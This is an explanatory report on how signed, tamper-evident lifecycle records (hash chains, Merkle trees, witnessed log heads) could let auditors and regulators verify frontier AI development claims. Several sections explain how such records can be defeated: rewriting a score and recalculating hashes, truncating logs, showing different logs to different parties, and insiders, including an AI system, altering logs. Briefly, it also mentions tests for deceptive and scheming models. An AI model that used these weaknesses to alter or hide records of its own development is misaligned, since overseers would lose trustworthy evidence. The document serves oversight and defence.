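# Audit trails for frontier AI development: how regulators and third-party auditors could use signed lifecycle records

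## What is a signed lifecycle record, and who would use it?

A signed lifecycle record is a log entry about one event in the life of an AI model, such as the start of a training run or the approval of a release. It records what happened, when, and who authorized it, and has a cryptographic signature that lets readers detect later changes. A model's audit trail is the ordered collection of these records. They are most needed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build largely out of public view.

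Frontier AI developers usually announce that they tested a model before releasing it, but outsiders cannot check which version the testers had, when they had it, or what else they found. For example, xAI reports in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety document it published alongside the model, that outside evaluators probed an early version's refusals of harmful requests and looked for deceptive and scheming behaviour. The results in the card come from the final deployed version unless xAI notes otherwise. xAI does not name the evaluators, identify the early version, explain how it differed from the released one, or report what the evaluators found.

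A model's name is little help in identifying which version is running. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, describes two different models in service at once under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT users got the August version, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI tells them apart by month. A forum essay, *Safety cases we can check together*, contrasts this with open-source software, where a published fingerprint can identify each component of a release. Frontier models have no such fingerprint, so the model behind a name may change without users knowing.

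### The stages of a model's life

The developer first collects text, images and other material, filters it, and settles on a fixed version of the dataset. In pretraining, computers use this data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model further with a smaller set of chosen examples, or with rewards for good answers. For Grok 4.20, xAI also lists a step between pretraining and fine-tuning called "mid-training", meant to improve particular knowledge and skills.

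Next come evaluation, approval and internal use, though the order varies between companies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that blocks internal use until it is complete. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of safety goals that the company has met, changed or dropped, describes a looser rule, under which the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit was finished. The company then had to complete the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". Dated records would show how long that period lasted.

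After release, the developer monitors the model, handles incidents, and often continues to train it. This continued training causes much of the trouble. Model K, an invented example whose audit trail holds eight records, will illustrate this.

| Record | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The developer registers the dataset | Data |
| E2 | Training starts | Training |
| E3 | The training system saves checkpoint A | Training |
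| E4 | Evaluators test checkpoint A | Evaluation |
| E5 | A manager approves the release of A | Approval |
| E6 | Further fine-tuning produces checkpoint B | Fine-tuning |
| E7 | The developer deploys checkpoint B | Release |
| E8 | Staff open an incident | Monitoring |

Suppose the developer announces that Model K passed its safety tests before release. E4 supports the statement for checkpoint A, but the public is using checkpoint B, and the trail contains neither an evaluation nor an approval of B. Nobody could discover this from the announcement alone, but someone with the eight records could find it in a minute.

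Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose similar records in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Their event types include dataset registration, saved checkpoints, evaluations, deployments and incidents. They also treat human decisions like technical events, so an approval or a waiver of a normal control gets its own entry with an owner, a reason and a scope. Ordinary engineering tools already log training settings and data versions in detail, but Ojewale and colleagues point out that these tools often omit who approved a change and on what conditions.

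### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from a file. One common procedure, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if E4 contains the hash of checkpoint A, an auditor who receives a file of weights can compute its hash and check whether it is the file E4 refers to. Checkpoint B would produce a different hash even if fine-tuning had changed only one weight. The comparison doesn't show how much changed or whether the change matters for safety.

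A digital signature connects a piece of data to the holder of a secret key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, suppose the secret key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the hash of a record is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A reader raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash of the record. If someone has edited the record so that its hash is now 5, the numbers don't match and the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, which makes that infeasible in practice.

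### Integrity, authenticity, completeness and truth

The reliability of a signed record covers at least four properties, and cryptography secures some of them much better than others, so a signature alone does not make a record reliable.

Integrity means that a record has not changed since its author wrote it. Cryptography lets a reader who has the original hash or signature detect any edit.

A record is authentic if it comes from the author it names. A valid signature shows only that someone used a particular secret key, so the company must also show whose key it is and that nobody stole it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that model producers attach signed claims to their models. According to the paper, the signature ties the author's identity to the contents of the claim, and the reader has to decide whether to trust that author.

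A trail is complete if it contains everything it should. Cryptography can only partly ensure this. Linking each entry to the one before makes the later removal of an entry detectable, but it can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Ojewale and colleagues describe a trail that passes its checks as complete "relative to the stored log". Model K's trail, for example, has no record of internal use. Its signatures would be equally valid whether no employee used the model before release or many did and no system recorded it.

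Truth means that the record's contents are correct, and cryptography cannot establish that. If the evaluators behind E4 used a badly designed test or entered the wrong score, their signature will still verify.

Developers can narrow this gap by automating record-keeping. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which a controlled platform runs the training, computes hashes of the dataset, the model and its measured results, and signs them. Users cannot run their own code during training, because that code could falsify the record. This greatly limits the platform, which accepts only pre-approved workflows for classification and regression (tasks such as sorting images or predicting a number) that are very different from training a frontier model. Recording a safety test automatically and accurately also does not make it a good test.

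### How a log differs from a model card and from an audit

A model card is a short published description of a model, its uses and its test results. System cards are similar but longer. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents "curated and static", because staff usually compile them by hand to summarise a model at one release point. A card for Model K that the developer wrote at the time of E5 would still describe checkpoint A after checkpoint B had replaced it. A log, by contrast, grows as events occur. The card is still better for the public, since it explains what a model is for and few people want to read thousands of log entries. The two work best together, because people can check the card against the log.

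Signing the finished model is a separate measure, which Google (2025) promotes so that users can verify where a model came from and that nobody has tampered with it on the way. This guards against an attacker who swaps the file, but it would not help with Model K, because the developer could validly sign checkpoint B and the signature would not show that the evaluation was missing. In a draft specification that has no standing as a standard, Sharif similarly complains that present tools protect single stages in isolation and that signatures on model files do not cover the origin of the training data.

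An audit is a judgement based on evidence, and a log is one kind of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as a third party rigorously verifying a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". The paper uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. In the paper, verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. Lifecycle records help most directly with verification. When an auditor evaluates whether the developer's standards were good or its tests hard enough, the records can do little more than point to the right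 files and people.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in this full sense did not exist as of December 2025. But they counted the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much an audit can conclude without relying on the developer's word. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko found that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents would be as helpless as one given none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". His warning suggests that a log can't do an auditor's work. It also supports keeping records with named owners and a searchable structure, which would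 at least help the auditor find out whom to ask about E5.

### The compliance officer, the auditor and the regulator

The compliance officer works inside the company and wants to know, preferably before release, whether staff followed the company's rules. One rule might be that no deployment goes ahead without an approval covering the same checkpoint. Software could apply this rule to Model K automatically and stop E7, since E5 covers only checkpoint A. When an incident such as E8 opens, the officer has to establish quickly which checkpoint was live and who had allowed it. Ojewale and colleagues observe that this information is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An unsigned log would often be enough for these purposes, because the officer mostly trusts the people who keep it. Signatures start to matter when the threat may come from an employee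 or an AI system inside the company that can alter the log.

Third-party auditors do not work for the developer and cannot just take its word, but at present they depend heavily on what developers choose to show them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6 using an unredacted copy and other materials that Anthropic shared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, a stage of a model's life that outsiders cannot observe at all. An auditor would want signed records to provide an unbroken path from the public claim to the test behind it, from the test to a checkpoint, and from the checkpoint to what is in service. In Model K the path breaks between E5 and E7. The auditor can then ask the developer whether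 anyone evaluated B, since the break could mean either that the developer skipped the test or that someone ran it and failed to log it.

A regulator wants to know whether a company has met its legal duties, and after an incident it wants an account that the company can no longer quietly revise. The regulator might not do the technical examination itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They propose that private auditors do the examinations while public authorities set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence and punish negligent audits. The regulator could then use the records to check the auditor as well as the developer. If an auditor had certified Model K, for example, the regulator could compare the checkpoint in the auditor's report with the one in E7.

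These interests partly conflict because the compliance officer's employer keeps the log, pays for it, and may face penalties for what is in it. The auditor and the regulator therefore have reason to care how the company writes its records and who else holds a copy.

### Whether any frontier developer keeps such a record

There is no known public example of a frontier developer keeping or publishing a signed record of a model's whole development. This is only weak evidence that developers don't keep such records privately. It is weaker still for companies other than Anthropic, because Anthropic maintains a dated public list of its safety goals.

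The nearest thing to a signed lifecycle record is on that list. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It wants AI to search them for security threats and for troubling behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The published goal doesn't mention signing these records or releasing them to outsiders, though Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap for security reasons. Separately, the company has begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes), which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. It has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. For Model K, such a check could confirm that checkpoint B was producing the answers after E7,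 but it wouldn't make the history in E1 to E6 any easier to verify.

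## What should be recorded, and who should sign?

Ojewale and colleagues propose one format for every record in an audit trail, whether a machine or a person wrote it. Each record includes an identifier, a timestamp, an event type, the source system and the actor responsible. Separate fields identify the model, the dataset and the deployment. A free-form field holds details such as a learning rate or the reason for an approval. Two hashes link the record to the one before it, and an optional field holds a signature.

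One weakness of this format is that the company chooses the label in the model field, so both of Model K's checkpoints could have the same label. Training tools can add a hash of the weights to the details, but the core format doesn't require it. For a safety audit, every record about a model should include the hash of the exact weights, even when a person writes the record.

### Machine events

Software would produce most of the records. Ojewale and colleagues attach small components, called emitters, to tools that developers already use. Training tools emit a record when fine-tuning starts, when a checkpoint is saved and when an evaluation finishes. These records include the code version, dataset version, settings and scores. Deployment tools emit a record when a model goes live, when more users get access or when someone changes the model's configuration. Once the model is in service,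 monitoring tools log requests, responses, triggered safety filters and incidents.

The trail should include configuration because a model can behave differently while its weights stay the same. A developer might rewrite the instructions that precede every conversation, connect the model to a search tool, or loosen a filter, all without changing the hash of the weights. The paper therefore treats prompts, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned items, and the record of each change must include the time and the responsible actor.

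### Human decisions

The same sequence includes three types of human decision. An approval allows an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A risk waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or within a limited scope. A sign-off, which the paper calls an attestation, is a person's formal statement, for instance that an evaluation was complete. Each record includes its owner, reason and scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

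Ojewale and colleagues treat decisions as equal in importance to technical events because many steps in a model's lifecycle depend on human judgement. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Technical logs could show which version answered the customer and what instructions it had. The bank's investigators would also need to know whether anyone had approved that version for that group of customers, and whether engineers had made emergency changes since.

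Keeping decisions in the same sequence also makes missing decisions easier to notice. If Model K's developer had knowingly released checkpoint B before testing it, there should be a waiver between E6 and E7, with a name and an expiry date. This works only if the company records all its decisions in the trail, since otherwise an auditor can infer very little from a missing one.

The format can't make people give good reasons. An officer can type "as discussed" in the reason field, and staff who expect an auditor to read their reasons may write less candidly.

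### The open-source library

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library, llm-audit-trail, to show that the format is practical. A developer adds a few lines to a training script that uses Hugging Face's Trainer, a common fine-tuning tool, and the library logs the run. Another component sits in front of a deployed model and logs hashes of requests and responses. Risk staff can record approvals, waivers and sign-offs from the command line without changing the application's code. All of these records go into one text file, one per line.

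The library links its records in a hash chain, but the paper doesn't describe a step for signing them. An approval therefore contains whatever name someone typed as the owner.

The demonstration covers fine-tuning and serving, and one sample script trains a model labelled "demo-imdb". A frontier training run is far larger and can occupy thousands of chips for months and involve many teams. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a busy system could generate millions of records, and they leave coordinating many writers at large scale to future work. The library is good evidence that recording is easy to add to ordinary projects, but weak evidence of what it would cost a frontier developer.

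### Model K's records in full

Model K's trail could look like this. E2 needs a new event type, since the paper's examples include the start of fine-tuning but not the start of pretraining.

| Record | Event type | Main fields | Hash recorded | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Dataset registered | Sources, licences, filters, version | Dataset | Data engineer |
| E2 | Training started | Code version, settings, link to E1 | Code and settings | Training system |
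| E3 | Checkpoint saved | Training step, link to E2 | Checkpoint A | Training system |
| E4 | Evaluation | Test, conditions, result | Checkpoint A, test set, results file | Outside evaluator |
| E5 | Approval | Owner, reason, conditions, link to E4 | Checkpoint A, evaluation report | Risk officer |
| E6 | Checkpoint saved | Parent checkpoint, new training data | Checkpoints A and B, new data | Training system |
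| E7 | Deployment completed | Service, time, configuration | Checkpoint B, configuration | Deployment tool |
| E8 | Incident opened | Time noticed, service, person in charge | First incident report | Duty engineer |

E6 has to include the hashes of both checkpoints A and B, or an auditor could not tell that B descends from the model the evaluator tested. Only a tool signed E7. The tool correctly recorded what it deployed, but no person has taken responsibility for putting B into service.

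E4 and E5 might read as follows, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | K-E4 | K-E5 |
| Timestamp | 9 March 2026, 16:20 UTC | 12 March 2026, 10:05 UTC |
| System | Evaluator's test software | Developer's approval tool |
| Actor | Lead evaluator (human) | Risk officer (human) |
| Event type | Evaluation | Approval |
| Model | Model K, checkpoint A, 7c1e… | Model K, checkpoint A, 7c1e… |
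| Dataset | Biological weapons test set, version 3, 52d8… | None |
| Deployment | None | Public chat service |
| Details | Model solved 38 of 200 tasks with safety filters off. Tests in English only. Access through the developer's server, whose signed statement gives the weights hash. Results file: 91bb… | Release approved because the score in E4 is below the company's limit of 60. Applies to checkpoint A only, with filters on. Evaluation report: b93a… |
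| Previous hash | 1b90… | e6a2… |
| Current hash | e6a2… | 40fd… |
| Signature | Made with the evaluator's key | Made with the risk officer's key |

The details in E4 let a later reader see which conditions the result applies to. A score of 38 with the filters off means something different from the same score with them on, and tests in English don't show how the model behaves in other languages. E5 records the limit the officer applied, so an auditor can question the limit itself.

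### The evidence an internal auditor would want

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists evidence that internal auditors would need in each phase of a model's life. These auditors check a company's controls and report directly to its board. Some of the evidence comes from machines and some from documents that people write. Testimony, meaning a person's own account, comes mainly from the interviews in the paper's sample audit plan.

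| Phase | Machine events | Documents | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | | Safety framework, risk limits, board minutes | Objections that the minutes report |
| Data | Data lineage records, filtering logs | Privacy assessments | |
| Development | Changes to code and settings | Bias-testing reports | |
| Evaluation | Raw attack logs, benchmark scores | Findings of adversarial testing | Interviews with evaluators |
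| Monitoring | Access logs, security events | Incident reports | Interviews with incident staff |

Ojewale and colleagues' format suits the machine events best. It can also refer to documents and include their hashes, but it captures testimony only if somebody writes it down. Gomez and colleagues also list the unreleased weights themselves, which are neither an event nor a document. They suggest checking cryptographically that the deployed version matches the one that passed the safety evaluation, a test that Model K would fail.

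Another of their tests is to search the board minutes for deployments that went ahead despite dissent or unresolved safety concerns. An approval record has fields for an owner and a reason, but none for a colleague who objected. Developers could easily add one, and it would help an auditor decide whom to interview.

### How much detail to keep

A log with too little detail is of little use after an incident. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit finding, in which the incident logs held too little of the conversation for investigators to work out what had happened. The company had also deleted key data under its standard retention rules before the investigation. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days. If E8 contained only a time and the word "incident", Model K's investigators would also have too little detail to work out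 what had happened.

A complete transcript is the other extreme. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for sessions with AI agents, which act through software tools with some independence. The format covers prompts, answers, tool use and, where available, the model's reasoning, and the draft recommends keeping the records for at least 12 months. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and tool results may contain personal data, and that the reasoning may contain confidential information. Training records are sensitive for a different reason, which is that a competitor could learn a great deal from a developer's data mixture and settings.

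Ojewale and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the trail holds hashes and redacted summaries, and points to fuller logs that fewer people can open. A company can also give outsiders a signed pointer, containing a record's location and a few harmless fields, so they can check the link without seeing the content.

This arrangement has two technical limits. No one can recover a deleted file from its hash, so the company must keep the underlying material for as long as an auditor might need it. Hashes are also poor at hiding short or predictable text. If a record contains the hash of a phone number, anyone can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and can show it to an auditor.

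Restricting access lets a company keep more detail at less risk. Gomez and colleagues would let general auditors read policies and governance documents. Technical specialists would examine weights and attack logs in a "clean room", a secure environment with no outside network access and no way to export data. The company would log what the specialists do there.

An audit trail that names a person for every action could also become a minute-by-minute account of an engineer's day. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs must not legitimise surveillance of workers. A sensible division would be to record people's names for decisions and system identities for routine events. The auditor could then still see who approved Model K's release without the company logging who restarted a training job at night.

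### Who should sign

A signature is most useful when it comes from whoever knows the fact and can answer for it. The training system should sign the checkpoints it saves, since no engineer can inspect the billions of numbers in a checkpoint and vouch for them. An engineer can sign for a choice, such as which sources to include in a dataset. The risk officer signs approvals and waivers, and an outside evaluator signs the results of its own tests.

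An evaluator can honestly sign only for what it observed. Evaluators often send questions to a model on the developer's server and never receive the weights, so they can't compute the hash. In E4, the evaluator's signature covers the score, but the statement that checkpoint A produced the answers comes from the developer's server. An auditor who sees only the evaluator's signature could easily assume the evaluator verified both.

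The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after its creation, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. In *Signing the Future* (2026), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads an AI security group there, describes how interns sabotaged other interns' training job by tampering with a checkpoint. The job then restarted from the damaged copy. A training system that signed each checkpoint and verified it before restarting would have detected the tampering, unless the interns could also use the system's key.

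AI agents make it harder to establish who acted. The draft format by Birkholz and colleagues marks each contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and leaves ultimate responsibility with people and organisations. If an agent starts Model K's fine-tuning, the agent should therefore have its own key, and E6 should also name the person or team responsible for the agent.

### What a single company key would lose

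Suppose one company key signs all eight records, and a manager wants to hide a bad result in E4. Anyone with access to the key can write a new E4 with a better score and give it a valid signature. The actor field doesn't help, because the same key signs every record, whichever name is in that field. A thief who copied the key could forge any of the records, and once the company discovered the theft, readers would have reason to doubt all eight.

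Separate keys limit this damage. If the evaluator signs E4 with a key that the developer has never held, the developer can still delete the record or refuse to show it, but can't change the score without invalidating the signature. The keys have to be controlled separately, because eight keys on one server under one administrator would give little more protection than one.

Individual signatures give the company more keys to issue, protect and withdraw when staff leave. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys, and describes short-lived certificates as an emerging alternative. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, uses these certificates, so signers have no permanent key to protect. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows, a reader verifies a model against a claimed identity and the service that confirms it. This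 would make individual signatures more practical for a large staff, although the company would then depend on the security of its login system.

### Signing the weights

Public tools already exist for signing a model's weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for this. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing program computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. To verify the model, a user checks the signature and compares the files' hashes with the list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. For very large models, the program can hash sections of a file in parallel.

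Adoption has begun, mainly on sites that distribute models for download. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Maruseac said in July 2026 that on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, the upload software signs models and the site verifies them. He also said the format still needed support from frameworks such as PyTorch, which developers use to train and run models, and from tools such as Ollama, which downloads models for users. In October 2026, Sun and Evans, two security specialists at Dell, still listed unsigned models among the main gaps in AI provenance.

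These figures have little bearing on closed frontier models, because their weights normally stay on the developer's servers and the public has nothing to verify. Signing would still help inside the company, where a deployment tool could reject any weights without a valid signature from the training system.

The current OpenSSF format holds only one claim per file, so a model with a long history could need tens of signature files. Maruseac's group plans to combine the claims in version 2, including those about test scores and about which model was derived from which. One proposal was a text file with a signature on each line, but Maruseac noted that someone could delete a line.

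### A draft for the whole lifecycle

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, with signed records for the training data, the weights, an optional compressed version of the model, the deployment and each output. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so a user could trace a single chatbot answer back through the signatures to the dataset.

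The chain does not record safety evaluations or human approvals. For Model K, it could link an answer to checkpoint B and B's training data, and every signature would verify even though nobody had tested B. It therefore complements the format of Ojewale and colleagues but could not replace it.

Sharif also divides the signing keys into levels. A root key lasts for years and signs the keys for each model family, which last for months. Keys that sign outputs last for days or weeks. These levels limit the harm if a low-level key leaks. But all the keys belong to the provider, and Sharif acknowledges that an attacker with the root key could forge the entire chain. To reduce this risk, Sharif's draft would keep the root key in secure hardware and have several people take part in creating and using it.

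The document is a single-author Internet-Draft that expired on 2 October 2026 with no known successor. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and the IETF, the internet standards body that hosts them, gives them no formal status. A draft gains standing if, for example, a working group adopts it.

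## How does a tamper-evident log show later changes?

Separate keys stop a developer from forging the evaluator's signature on E4, but the developer still keeps the log and could delete records or rewrite its own. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable if someone outside the company holds an earlier log head, a short signed value that commits the developer to every record in the log when it was signed.

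### Linking the records

The simplest design is a hash chain, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their library. Each record's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the record before it:

h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ E4)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h₃ is the hash stored with E3, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. E1 has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from a fixed value, which in the library is the word "GENESIS".

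To check a chain, a reader recalculates every hash from the start and compares the results with the stored values. Suppose a manager edits E4 to change the number of biological weapons tasks Model K solved from 38 to 18. The hash of E4 changes from e6a2… to 83c7…, but E5 still contains e6a2… as its previous hash, so the check fails there. The manager can update E5 to match, but this changes E5's own hash and breaks the link to E6, so the manager would have to update every later entry too. The table shows the results, with invented hashes.

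| Record | Original hash | After editing E4 only | After recalculating the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 1b90… | 1b90… | 1b90… |
| E4 | e6a2… | 83c7… | 83c7… |
| E5 | 40fd… | 40fd… (check fails) | 5d1e… |
| E6 | 9a37… | 9a37… | c204… |
| E7 | 2c6b… | 2c6b… | 71f9… |
| E8 | d815… | d815… | 0ea4… |

### What a chain cannot detect on its own

If the records are unsigned, the manager can finish the repair. The hash function is public, and recalculating four more hashes takes a fraction of a second. The chain in the last column passes the check because every hash matches the edited records. Removing E8 is even easier because E1 to E7 need no changes.

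Signatures that cover the hashes make the edit harder, because the manager would need new signatures from the signers of E4 to E8. But they don't reveal the removal of E8, because the seven remaining signatures are all still valid.

The verifier in Ojewale and colleagues' library can't detect on its own that records are missing from the end of a log. It reads only the log file, then reports whether the hashes match and how many records it checked. If the file stopped at E7, the verifier would report a valid chain of seven records, and an auditor who didn't know about the eighth would have no reason to suspect that it was missing. Their claim that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail is therefore too strong for this library.

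The claim becomes true if the auditor has a log head from outside the developer's control. In a hash chain, the latest hash can serve as the head. An auditor who saved d815… after E8 would notice that the rewritten chain ends in 0ea4… and the shortened one in 2c6b…. A head saved after E5 would still expose the edit to E4, but not the removal of E8, so auditors need to collect heads regularly. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamping or a public log to strengthen the trail, but detecting truncation requires some outside copy.

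Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that two different sequences of records can't end in the same hash unless someone finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If the final hashes match, the last records and the hashes before them must also match, or they would form a collision. The same reasoning applies to each earlier record, back to the first. A single 32-byte hash is therefore enough to identify the whole history.

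In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 simulated actions by an AI agent. They edited or deleted events at ten positions, including the last two. With only a hash chain, their verifier detected the tampering at nine positions and missed it at the final event, which has no later record to check it against. But the simulated attacker left all the later hashes unchanged. An attacker who recalculated them would have escaped detection at every position, so the 90% detection rate is little evidence that a hash chain would expose tampering by a developer that controls its own log.

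### The Merkle tree

A hash chain is also awkward to check. To confirm that E4 belongs under a particular head, an auditor needs every later record, and a frontier developer may have millions of them, many confidential. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact definition, which produces this tree for Model K:

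```
                        root
                ┌─────────┴─────────┐
               h1–4                h5–8
           ┌────┴────┐         ┌────┴────┐
          h1–2      h3–4      h5–6      h7–8
         ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
         h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
         E1  E2    E3  E4    E5  E6    E7  E8
```

In the bottom row of hashes, h4 is the hash of record E4 alone. The log joins h3 and h4 and hashes the result to get h3–4. It keeps combining pairs this way until one hash, the root, depends on all eight records. Before hashing, the log adds a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

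An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. Suppose the auditor has E4 and a trusted copy of the root. The developer supplies three more hashes: h3, h1–2 and h5–8. The auditor then does four calculations:

1. Hash E4 to get h4.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
3. Combine h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
4. Combine h1–4 with h5–8 and compare the result with the root.

If the developer has changed even one character of E4, the result won't match. The auditor never needs to see the other seven records.

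A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root on 12 March, just after E5. With five records, the tree has E1 to E4 on the left and E5 alone on the right, so the old root is the hash of h1–4 and h5. After E8, the developer supplies four hashes: h1–4, h5, h6 and h7–8. The auditor first combines h1–4 with h5 and checks that the result matches the saved root. Next, the auditor combines h5 with h6 to get h5–6, then h5–6 with h7–8 to get h5–8, and finally h1–4 with h5–8, which should give the new root. If someone had edited E4 after 12 March, h1–4 would have changed, and no set of four hashes could produce both roots.

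The proofs stay small because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. In a log of a billion records, an inclusion proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a consistency proof needs at most one more hash. Neither proof shows that a search of the log has returned every matching record; that requires other methods.

### Log heads and outside timestamps

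In a Merkle-tree log, the head contains the number of records, the root hash and the log's signature. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for countersigning log heads, gives an example head that covers more than 20 million entries in a few lines of text. (The specification calls a head a "checkpoint", which is unrelated to checkpoints of model weights.) Because the developer signs each head, it can't plausibly disown one later without claiming that someone stole its key.

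The developer also controls the clock that dates its records, so an auditor may want timestamps from an outside party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a standard way to get them. The developer sends a hash of the record to an outside timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. Under the protocol, the authority may not examine the hash except to check its length, so it learns nothing about the record and does not vouch for its contents.

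A token dated 12 March 2026 at 10:06 proves that E5 existed by then. It doesn't prove that the risk officer wrote E5 at 10:05, as the record claims, or that the decision happened then. The officer could have written the record a week earlier, or approved the release informally in February and recorded it in March. Backdating is harder, because if the officer wrote E5 on 20 March and dated it 12 March, the company couldn't get a token dated before 20 March, and an auditor could ask about the eight-day gap.

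The links between records also limit how early each record could have been finished. E5 contains the hash of E4, so nobody could have finished E5 before E4 existed. An auditor can set a similar limit by giving the evaluator a new random number on the morning of a test and asking for it to be included in the record. The evaluator can't have completed the record before receiving the number, but could have run the test earlier.

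Timestamps also can't always show the order of events that happen almost together. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, their times alone establish which came first only if they are more than two seconds apart. Adams and colleagues also allow an authority to guarantee the order of its tokens. The order could matter when one program approves a model and another deploys it a moment later.

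### Showing different logs to different people

A developer could pass all the checks above by keeping two logs. Suppose E4 records a failing score. The developer puts E4 in one log and sends the evaluator a valid inclusion proof. It then shows the regulator a second log, which starts with the same E1 to E3 but omits E4. Both logs only grow, so every consistency proof either party requests will succeed. The evaluator and the regulator would discover the deception only if they compared what they had received.

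Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because their specification leaves the remedies to others. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' experiments, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of the split logs. The verifier detected all of them once the logs were compared with heads the team had published on a blockchain.

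Witnesses can help detect later changes to a log. A witness is an outside party that records the latest head it has seen from the log. When the log produces a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof, which shows that entries have only been added since the old head. If the proof is valid, the witness countersigns the new head. According to *tlog cosignature*, the countersignature means that the new head was the largest consistent one the witness had seen from that log at the stated time.

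One honest witness can show that a log only grows, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, but detecting a split log takes several. Suppose readers accept a head only if three of five witnesses have countersigned it. Any two groups of three share at least one member, and an honest witness would refuse to countersign two conflicting heads. If one or two witnesses might be dishonest, readers could require four signatures, since any two groups of four share at least three members. This works only if the evaluator and the regulator rely on the same five witnesses. If each has a separate set, the developer can show a different log to each set.

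Witnesses never see the records, so a company can keep them confidential. Model K's developer could have its heads countersigned by a regulator, two audit firms and two universities, and the heads would disclose only how many records the log contains. A witness could use that count to notice a burst of activity before a release. But witnesses can't notice a false record, because they don't read the records.

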